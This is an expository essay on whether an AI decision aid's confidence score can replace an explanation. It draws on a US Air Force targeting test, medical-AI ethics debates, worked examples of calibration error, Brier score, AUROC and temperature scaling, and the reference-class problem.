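# Can an AI decision aid's confidence score replace an explanation?

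## Confidence scores, explanations and the question of whether one can replace the other

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, classification or forecast to use in making a decision. Hospitals use such aids to read scans, banks use them to screen loan applications, and armed forces use them to find vehicles and missiles in imagery. Many of them use neural networks, whose internal numbers users cannot read as reasons. Such an aid can still give each output a confidence score, which is a number or phrase for how likely that output is to be right. An explanation is an account of why the aid produced this output in this case. Most neural networks can produce some kind of score with almost no extra work, while a faithful explanation takes more work and may not be available at all. It is therefore useful to know whether a score can serve one purpose of an explanation,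 which is to alert the user that a particular recommendation may be wrong.

### The Air Force test

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which an AI program's confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account. Simpson said the experimental target-recognition program first worked on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The low accuracy worried Simpson less than the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, and he called it "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data, not the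 algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such systems.

Simpson probably made the remarks at a military intelligence conference. An official photograph by Scrinopskie (2021), in *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21*, shows him speaking there on Monday 6 December, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the article in its news digest a week later. The Air Force never published how many images the test used, what kind of model it was, how the program computed its confidence, or how accurate it had been under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so no outsider can tell which change made the program perform worse. Later retellings have left out these uncertainties. Air Force Times, in a 2026 article on military targeting, attributed the 25% figure to "real conditions", although the original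 article describes only a test with a second sensor's data.

The 90% could be the average score or the share of outputs that passed some cut-off for counting as confident. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) uses the test as its motivating example and takes the figure as the success rate that the algorithm reported for itself. Suppose that means an average score of 90%. If a quarter of the outputs were right and all of those scored 100%, the wrong outputs must have averaged about 87%. An analyst looking at a typical false detection would then have seen a high score beside it.

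Published experiments make the drop in accuracy plausible. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, varying the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at one angle were right 83–89% of the time at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same amount of data over more angles did not help.

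The same problem occurs outside radar. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks computer-generated objects, upright and rotated, and asked them to choose between two names for each. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five pure vision networks scored 70.1%, though four of the five made no mistakes on the upright objects. The researchers had chosen about half of the rotated images because they had fooled another network, which biased the test somewhat against networks. On the other rotated images, the best vision network still scored only 82%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, so weakness on odd viewpoints is common but not inevitable.

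### Track record, score and explanation

Simpson's analysts could have had the program's track record (how often it has been right over many past or test cases), its confidence score for the detection on the screen, or an explanation of that detection. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a related distinction between trusting a model to behave reasonably once in service and trusting a prediction enough to act on it. A track record is mainly relevant to trust in the model.

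An aid's overall accuracy rate cannot, on its own, show which outputs are wrong, because it is the same for every case. If an aid is right in 90 tests out of 100, its user has the same "90%" to go on for the ten wrong outputs as for the ninety right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write that if two models are both right 90% of the time, the more useful one is the model whose confidence drops on the other 10%.

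A track record also applies only to the conditions in which someone has measured the aid's performance. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An operator who knew only the overall figure would rely on the system far too much in fog.

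The obvious remedy is to break the track record down by condition, such as weather or viewing angle. This would help a good deal, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of and tested. Shaya notes that in real radar systems the geometry from which an image was collected is known, so an operator could look up the accuracy for that angle before reading the output. If the Air Force had tested its program from near-vertical beforehand, the operator could have seen in a table that it performed badly at that angle, which the score did not show. Even then, if the table gives 57% accuracy for a condition, the operator can't tell which detections are in the other 43%.

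A system can also have a good track record because it relies on the wrong evidence. On MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, Shaya's network scored 99%. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on what was left. It still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time from the surrounding ground, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer set of civilian vehicles, a network that scored 96.8% in familiar scenes scored 22.8% in new ones, and 30.8% with the background removed. Ribeiro and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in text. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test posts from the same collection, but 57% on fresh web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the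 misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the fresh pages (69%), so choosing by the original test score would have favored the version that did worse on new material.

Ribeiro and colleagues used explanations to show that a text classifier was relying on irrelevant words. Their method, LIME, hides random parts of an input, records how the output changes, and produces a short weighted list of the parts that mattered in that case. When the classifier sorted posts about religion and atheism, the list for one post contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw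 which patches of each photograph drove the output, three trusted it, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

This small study used a deliberately flawed classifier and did not compare explanations with confidence scores. It does show that an explanation can provide a kind of warning that a score cannot. Seeing that the classifier relied on snow gave the students reason to doubt even its correct outputs, and something to look for in the next photograph. A low score gives a user reason to check an output but does not indicate what to check.

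But explanations, like confidence scores, can sometimes mislead, because they do not always make it clear that a prediction is uncertain. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) looked at explanations of predictions that a model had made with low confidence. The paper suggests that people may simply check whether the top factors look sensible, and sensible factors appeared whatever the model's confidence. In principle, a reader could notice the uncertainty by adding up the factors for and against and seeing that they nearly cancelled out.

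Some definitions of explanation are so broad that the question of whether a confidence score can replace one does not arise. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. One of its four principles, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only with sufficient confidence in its output. On that view, withholding an answer because the score is low is part of being explainable. The question arises only under a narrower definition, where an explanation gives a reason for the output and a bare number or refusal does not.

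### Where a score comes from

"Confidence" can refer to several different measurements. An image classifier usually gives every possible label a value, scaled so that the values add up to one, and outputs the label with the largest value, which serves as the confidence score. A language model similarly assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step of writing. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers tend to score lower simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. Users of a chat system rarely see these internal probabilities.

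Users do see the text a language model writes, which can include a stated confidence such as "I am 80% sure". The model can also hedge, express doubt or refuse to answer, and people read that behaviour as a sign of confidence whether or not anyone designed it as one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model may have sound internal probabilities and a poor stated confidence, or the reverse. Evidence about one kind of score therefore does not carry over to another without a fresh test. Developers can also put the same question to a model many times and measure how often the answers agree. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) lists this method alongside internal probability and stated confidence. Simpson did not say which kind of score the Air Force program used, but an internal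 probability is the most likely for an image-recognition program.

### What makes a score good or bad

Two properties of confidence scores matter most, and people often confuse them. Calibration is how closely the scores match the frequency of correct outputs. If scores are well calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored at 80% are correct. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar scores. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whatever the numerical values of the scores.

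The Air Force program was badly calibrated, with a gap of about 65 percentage points if 90% was its average score. Its discrimination is unknown. If every correct detection had scored 100% and every wrong one 87%, the average would still have been about 90% and the scores would still have been useless as probabilities, but an operator who rejected everything below 95% would have caught every mistake. Simpson's remarks are also compatible with scores that had no such pattern. To know where to put the cut-off, an operator would have had to check some near-vertical images against the truth, and nobody had done that testing in advance.

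With this kind of cut-off, the aid abstains when its confidence is too low, which means it either gives no answer or refers the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the aid answers. A stricter cut-off usually removes more errors but lowers coverage, which leaves more work for the analysts.

The remaining terms concern what can make a score unreliable. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an aid was trained and tested on and those it now receives, caused for example by a new sensor or angle. An unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution, is a single input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of an apple in a system for naming birds. Preference tuning is a stage after a language model's initial training in which developers train it to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly.

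### The question and its conditions

Engineers also use explanations for debugging, and some laws require reasons for decisions about people. A confidence score can't serve either purpose. The narrower question is whether a score, or a refusal to answer when the score is low, can replace an explanation in warning the user in time that a recommendation may be wrong.

To replace an explanation, a confidence score must apply to the user's particular case. But *Local Calibration* (2021) points out that the reliability of an individual prediction is generally impossible to measure, so any evidence for a score comes from averages over groups of cases. The score must also be reliable in the conditions of use, which the Air Force program's score was not. A language model's score must remain reliable after training, including the preference tuning that makes the model pleasant to use. A stated confidence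 must carry real information about how likely the model is to be right, since a model can write "80%" merely because people write such things. Finally, users must check the aid's answer when the score is low and remain careful enough when it is high.

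## The argument for accepting a number instead of a reason

The argument for giving a user a confidence score and no explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user needs to know whether to rely on this output.
2. Whether to rely on it depends on how likely it is to be wrong.
3. A sound confidence score gives that likelihood.
4. Therefore the user does not need an explanation in order to be warned.

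The second premise leaves out the harm a mistake would do, but users can account for that harm without knowing the aid's reasons. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from breast cancer diagnosis, in which telling a sick patient that she is healthy is 100 times as harmful as telling a healthy patient that she is sick. If the probability of cancer is *p*, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of 100*p* and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The aid should therefore report cancer whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%, regardless of how it arrived at *p*.

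The third premise is an empirical claim, and it was false for the Air Force program. We can still grant it for now, because the argument might fail even if the score were perfect.

### The case for doing without reasons

Most of the case comes from medicine, where people already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy should come before explainability in medical AI. As Grote (2023) summarises it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London reasons that medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why, so hospitals should judge an opaque aid as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomised trial. *“Just” accuracy?*, which disagrees with London about what fairness requires, quotes his remark that opaque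 decisions "are commonplace in medicine".

A plausible reason can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Until clinical trials showed this was false, a surgeon could have given every patient a clear but wrong explanation for the operation.

Another weakness of explanations of AI outputs is that they often come from a second program. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that this program may produce an appealing heat map or decision tree but is itself opaque. The user then needs some reason to believe that it represents the original system correctly, which is the problem the explanation was meant to solve.

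Some evidence supports this worry. Grote describes tests by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's output. The researchers compared maps for a trained network with maps for an untrained network with random settings. They also compared maps for a network trained on scrambled labels with maps for one trained normally. The maps often stayed the same, so they can't have been showing what the networks had learned. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, likewise finds that many explanation methods are unstable and only loosely faithful to the model.

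Even an accurate heat map can mislead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes what critics call the interpretability gap, which is that the map shows which area mattered but not why, so clinicians are likely to assume that the system noticed whatever they noticed themselves. Holm reports that Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) therefore advise against using explanations to justify individual outputs, and recommend thorough validation across diverse populations instead. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, the same critics accept that explanations can help people understand a system's general behaviour, but object to using them on single cases, where users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

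Bhatt and colleagues come closest to arguing for a score in place of an explanation. They write that understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough to judge whether it is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task, and they propose reporting its uncertainty as a form of transparency. They call this form "complementary" to explanation in their abstract but "alternative" in their introduction, and only an alternative would let a developer leave the explanation out. They also require calibration, because badly calibrated uncertainty gives users false information. Clinicians seem to want both uncertainty and explanation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals at least slightly agreed that they needed to know the uncertainty, and 21 thought an explanation of the individual recommendation was important.

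### From a validated system to a score for one case

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Ghassemi and colleagues all defend validation of a whole system, which differs from trusting a score for one output. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) takes the same position, arguing that trust should rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions made with patients. Such studies could show that patients do better when doctors use an aid, yet leave it unknown whether outputs scored at 95% are right more often than those scored at 60%.

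Durán and Jongsma's main example is dose-AI, an imagined program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff may trust a given dose because dose-AI is a reliable system, a view they call computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results are artefacts of the model, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgment. All of this evidence could exist for a program that produces no confidence scores, and it would apply equally to right and wrong doses.

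Grote makes a similar objection by comparing aids with drugs. A trial measures a drug's average effect, which does not determine the best treatment for one patient. Likewise, an aid's overall performance may not show whether it is reliable in a particular case. He also finds Durán and Jongsma's definition of reliability too weak. It requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor predecessor would qualify.

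Some of the same researchers have taken the further step. Andrew Beam, who wrote the 2021 critique of explanations with Ghassemi, also co-wrote *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021), which argues that developers often neglect the uncertainty of individual predictions, and that medical models should estimate it and abstain when it is high. Jongsma co-wrote an editorial on a related theme, *Computer Says* (Starke, Drogt and Jongsma), which treats epistemic humility (a willingness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge) as a condition for people and AI to work together.

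Doctors ask for this kind of information too. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital that built a model to estimate risk in patients with rare tumours of the thymus, using CT scans from over ten years. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be about the prediction for a new patient, given that they could not enlarge the dataset.

Reliabilism extends fairly easily to scores, because a score also has a track record. A user can be justified in believing "95%" if about 95% of past outputs with that score were right. But someone has to test the scores separately, because a trial of the aid's recommendations doesn't test them. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Grote notes that a drug's measured effect is often expected to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas an aid's performance can change severely at another hospital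 in the same city. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because a complex device can fail in ways that its operator must know how to control.

### Whether a score would satisfy Holm

Holm names and defines the two sides of the medical debate. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque output only if she has access to an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand why the system gave it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. The two views conflict when a validated system comes with no explanation.

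Holm defends the Explanation View only for some decisions and accepts that validation alone may sometimes justify deferring to an aid. To Holm, validation seems insufficient when clinician and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The clinician can tell her that the system is very accurate and list the side effects, but cannot tell her why this operation is more likely to give good results than the alternatives. Holm also thinks clinicians are responsible for the evidence they present, so they must be able to justify relying on it.

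If the system adds that it is 95% confident, that could help with a diagnosis. Holm quotes a passage that lists missing information about "the confidence of a given diagnosis" among the things that can leave a patient poorly equipped to consent. The number helps much less with the operation, because "95% likely to be the best treatment" does not specify what counts as best. A patient who would accept a higher risk of recurrence to avoid surgery needs to know the likely survival, recurrence and side effects under each option.

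A fuller set of numbers could meet much of Holm's demand, even if nobody could explain how the model produced them. Durán and Jongsma suggest a similar arrangement, in which the system ranks several suitable treatments and describes their risks and side effects, and the physician explains what the treatments would involve, not how the algorithm works. They agree with Holm that a reliable output does not settle what to do. If an aid predicts that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects, and both may be trying to put safety first.

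A clinician who had only numbers would still have little to say if the patient asked why the system rated surgery as better for her in particular. But this would be true even if the aid never made a mistake. Holm's argument is thus a good reason to want explanations for shared decisions, but only a weak objection to using a score as a warning.

### Two aids that both report 95%

Suppose two aids assess the same building, and each reports a 95% chance that it is an ammunition depot. One relies on this morning's imagery, which shows army trucks outside, and the other relies on a ten-year-old database record. If both scores are perfectly calibrated, the argument for accepting a score instead of a reason implies that an officer should treat the two reports alike.

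A good score would already reflect the age of the record behind the second report. If ten-year-old records were often wrong, a calibrated aid would give lower scores to outputs based on them, and 95% is the score after that adjustment. Many people would still trust the report less because the record is old, but an officer who did so for that reason alone would be counting the same doubt twice, and would do worse over many cases than a colleague who followed the score.

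But the score cannot reflect what only the officer knows. Suppose she knows that the building's owner sold it to a private firm five years ago. Armies sometimes rent or seize private buildings, so it could still be a depot. The invented figures below show how much the sale could matter for each aid.

| | Old record | This morning's imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings scored at 95% | 100 | 100 |
| Real depots among them | 95 | 95 |
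| Real depots sold five years ago | 1 | 19 |
| Other buildings sold five years ago | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that a sold building is a depot | 1 in 5 (20%) | 19 in 21 (about 90%) |

The sale happened after the old record was made, so the officer should reduce the 95% score based on that record to 20%. The other 95% score is based on imagery showing the trucks there this morning, so she should reduce it only to about 90%. If she sees only the two scores, she can't tell which correction to make.

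Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. Let *s* be the score, *E* the evidence the aid used and *K* the officer's extra knowledge. The revised odds that the building is a depot are

*s* / (1 − *s*) × P(*K* | depot, *E*) / P(*K* | not depot, *E*).

A score of 95% makes the first fraction 19. The second is the probability of what the officer knows if the building is a depot, divided by its probability if the building is not, both given the aid's evidence. It is about 1/76 if the aid used the old record and 1/2 if it used the imagery. The score is enough only if the second fraction would be the same whatever evidence the aid had used, or if the officer knows nothing relevant that the aid lacks.

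The weak point in the original argument is therefore the phrase "how likely it is to be wrong". In the third premise, it refers to the likelihood given the aid's evidence, but the second premise requires the likelihood given everything the user knows. The two can be equal for a clerk who sorts thousands of images with no other information, but far apart for an officer who has served in the area for years.

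A defender of the score could ask developers to add inputs for what the officer knows, such as a field for recent changes of ownership. This would work for facts that somebody thought to include. But the officer cannot enter everything she knows about a district, and she may not realise that a sale five years ago matters until she sees that the record is ten years old.

A reason can also give the user a fact to check. An officer who knows that the second aid used an old record can ask for a new photograph. That would be less useful for checking the other aid, which already had one. Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about medical data. If an explanation picks out a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a clinician can consider whether the output makes sense given those values. A heat map gives the clinician much less to check because individual pixels have no such meaning, and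 the same would be true for an officer looking at a highlighted roof.

Knowing about a defect in the aid has much the same effect. Grote cites a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist who knew this would have grounds to reject an output that depended on a text marker, however high its confidence score.

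Sometimes the defect lies in how people use the aid. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. A perfectly calibrated score would have reproduced this pattern, and a doctor who used it to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed intensive care. Seeing "asthma" listed as a reason for low risk would alert most doctors to the problem. A reliabilist could fairly reply that nobody had validated the network for that decision, but the doctor still needs some way to notice that the score doesn't fit the decision.

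Reasons also matter when a user combines reports, because the user can't tell from two 95% scores whether the aids relied on the same evidence. Suppose a building was equally likely to be a depot or something else before either aid reported. If the two aids used independent evidence, their reports together give odds of 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, that it is a depot, a probability of about 99.7%. If both relied on the same old record, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 95%.

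None of this helps if the stated reason is false. If an explanation attributed an output to this morning's imagery when it really came from the old record, the officer would lose the grounds for doubt, so the critics' complaints about unfaithful explanations matter here. *In humble defence* also warns that users may wrongly dismiss a model when its explanation conflicts with their beliefs, and *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But the officer in this example needs only the source and date of the data, not an account of a network's inner workings. Ordinary software can record the source and date accurately, and although they are only a partial explanation, they avoid much of the problem with heat maps.

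A low score can need explaining as well. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, observes that a single confidence number can seem opaque to clinicians. A surgeon may want to know whether the uncertainty comes from a lack of data on similar patients, a flaw in the image or the model itself. The cause affects what to do next, because a new scan may fix a blurred image but will not make up for a lack of data on a rare disease. Bhatt and colleagues describe a method called CLUE that identifies which features of an input make a model uncertain. A developer who used it would be adding an explanation to the score.

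### Accountability, contesting and learning

Explanations warn users of errors, but they also help people hold institutions accountable. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires explanations as well as accurate predictions. A systematic review of the debate, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, found a related argument that the need for explanations grows with the moral weight of the decision. On that view, an aid that recommends whom to attack would need explanations more than one that sorts photographs, even if their scores were equally good.

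People also use explanations to contest decisions. *The Right to Explanation in AI* reports that many countries have written a right to explanation into law, though there is no agreed definition of one. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* proposes that an explanation should do at least one of three things: show the main factors behind a prediction, identify the factors that decisively affected it, or account for divergent results. A confidence score does none of these, so a loan applicant told only that the bank is 97% confident she will default has nothing specific to dispute.

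Learning is a third use of explanations. Grote cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which saliency maps helped medical students notice cues they would otherwise have missed. This is an advantage over a bare number, but the researchers left open whether it reduces diagnostic errors. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* makes the general point that accurate predictions, faithful explanations, users' understanding and benefit to patients each need separate evidence.

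An explanation given for these uses can also warn of error. If the bank tells the applicant that her low income was the main factor, and she sees that it recorded her income incorrectly, her complaint reveals a mistake that the 97% could not have shown. Like the officer who knew about the sale, she has information that the aid lacks, but she is the subject of the decision and may never see the score.

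## What a calibrated score says about a single case

A confidence score is usually judged sound if it is calibrated. A calibrated score gives the likelihood of error only for a group of outputs, and the output on the screen may be an unusual member of that group. The argument for giving users a score instead of an explanation assumes that a sound score gives the likelihood that a particular output is wrong.

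### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(output is right | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Nobody can check this exactly, because a score can take infinitely many values and a test contains only so many cases. Researchers therefore sort the outputs into bins with similar scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between accuracy and average score by the size of the bin:

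ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in bin *m* and *N* is the total. The result depends partly on the bins, since an overconfident output and an underconfident one can cancel out if they fall in the same bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

Suppose two aids each make 1,000 recommendations and are each right 900 times. Aid A gives every recommendation a score of 90%. Aid B gives 800 of its recommendations a score of 98%, and 784 of those (98%) are right. It gives the other 200 a score of 58%, and 116 of those (58%) are right. Each score matches the share of recommendations that are right, so both aids are perfectly calibrated and have an ECE of zero.

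Aid A's score is its overall accuracy, repeated on every case, so it doesn't help a user identify which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. A user of Aid B who checks every recommendation scored at 58% will catch 84 of the 100 errors, but will also check 116 recommendations that were right. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do and how much work the checks take.

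### Measures that separate the two aids

The Brier score does distinguish between them. It is the average squared difference between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. Aid A's confidence is off by 0.1 on 900 cases and by 0.9 on 100, so its Brier score is 0.09. Aid B's is about 0.064.

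An aid gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its real chance of being right, without exaggerating or hedging. If that chance is *q* and the aid reports *p*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks this property because any aid can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, as Aid A does.

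The Brier score also splits into parts. In the version that Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out before proposing a new one, it equals

uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both aids. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that this is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the average, and Aid A is exactly such a forecaster. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the outputs that received it, which is zero for both aids. (Many authors call this term "reliability", although a lower value is better.) Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score lies from the overall accuracy. For Aid A it is zero. For Aid B it is

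0.8 × (0.98 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.90)² = 0.0256,

and 0.09 − 0.0256 gives the 0.064.

The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of right output > score of wrong output) + ½ P(the scores are equal).

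An AUROC of 1 means the score separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, there are 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong output. A tie counts as half, so Aid A, which ties on every pair, scores 0.5. Aid B scores the right output higher in 784 × 84 = 65,856 pairs, scores the wrong one higher in 1,856, and ties on the remaining 22,288, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

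| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores given | 90% on all 1,000 | 98% on 800, 58% on 200 |
| Errors with the lowest score the aid gives | 100 of 100, along with every right answer | 84 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.064 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would stay the same if Aid B reported 30% and 20% instead. For that reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful than calibration in deployment. For a warning, however, the order seems more important, because developers can usually correct the numbers afterwards but cannot correct the order as easily. Buyers may struggle to find out about either. The same researchers checked the public reports on nine recent language models and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

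### Recalibration

Neural networks often need this repair. When Guo and colleagues trained networks on standard collections of images and documents, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and reached 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories. Small networks from earlier decades had been much better calibrated. The researchers' explanation is that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still reduce the error measure used in training by becoming more confident, and a larger network has more capacity to do so. During one stretch of training, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

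The standard repairs adjust the network's scores without changing the network, using labelled cases not used in training. Platt scaling, for yes-or-no questions, takes the raw value *z* from which the network computes its probability and replaces the probability with 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*)). The developer picks the *a* and *b* that make the known answers as probable as possible. Temperature scaling works for any number of labels and divides every label's raw value by a single number, *T*, before converting the values to probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

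*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. The paper also describes how the method fails if the network makes no mistakes on the labelled cases, because the best-fitting *T* is then zero and every later score becomes 100%. An aid that is right 98% of the time will more likely than not get 30 cases in a row right, so a small calibration set can make an accurate aid badly overconfident.

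Suppose Aid B's recommendations had two possible answers and it had originally been overconfident, giving 99.96% where it now gives 98% and 65.6% where it now gives 58%. The original scores are odds of 2,401 to 1 and about 1.9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which makes them 49 to 1 and about 1.38 to 1, or 98% and 58%. The aid is now calibrated, but the same 200 cases have the lower scores and its AUROC is still 0.86. A user who checked those cases would have caught the same 84 errors before this change. Even the overconfident version had a Brier score of about 0.066, much better than that of the perfectly calibrated Aid A.

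Recalibration cannot help separate Aid A's right answers from its wrong ones, because any rule that changes 90% to another number changes it for all 1,000 cases. Some language-model agents have nearly the same problem. Developers can recalibrate their scores, but the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

With two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases, and Platt scaling preserves the order of the probabilities it adjusts as long as *a* is positive. With three or more answers, temperature scaling still never changes which label is most probable, but it can change the order of the cases, because the top label's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three labels in which one input's top probability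 is initially higher than another's, at 57.6% against 51.2%, but lower at a temperature of 3, at 41.1% against 42.8%. According to the paper, such swaps should affect too few inputs to make much difference.

### One case, many groups

Suppose that 40 of the 800 cases Aid B scored at 98% came from a newly installed sensor, and that all 16 errors in the 800 were among those 40. Nothing in the table changes, because none of the measures depends on which sensor a case came from. Aid B is still right on 784 of the 800 and still perfectly calibrated. But it is right on all 760 cases from the old sensors and on only 24 of the 40 from the new one, or 60%.

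An operator looking at a new-sensor detection scored at 98% would do better to assume a 60% chance that it is right. But 60% is also a group average. If half of the 40 images were taken in the morning, with 18 right, and half in the afternoon, with 6 right, the figure for an afternoon image is 30%. The same detection belongs to several groups with different accuracy: all recommendations (90% right), those scored at 98% (98%), those with that score from the new sensor (60%), and the afternoon images among those (30%). Narrowing the group further eventually leaves only the detection itself, which is either right or wrong.

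Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it with the risk that a man named Sam will die within 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which characteristics the insurer chooses. Adding more characteristics does not obviously stabilize the rate, and it shrinks the group until only Sam is left. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reports that valid medical risk models can give the same patient very different risks, because each uses different risk factors and so puts the patient in a different group.

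No one can measure one person's probability directly because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, the event is not repeated.

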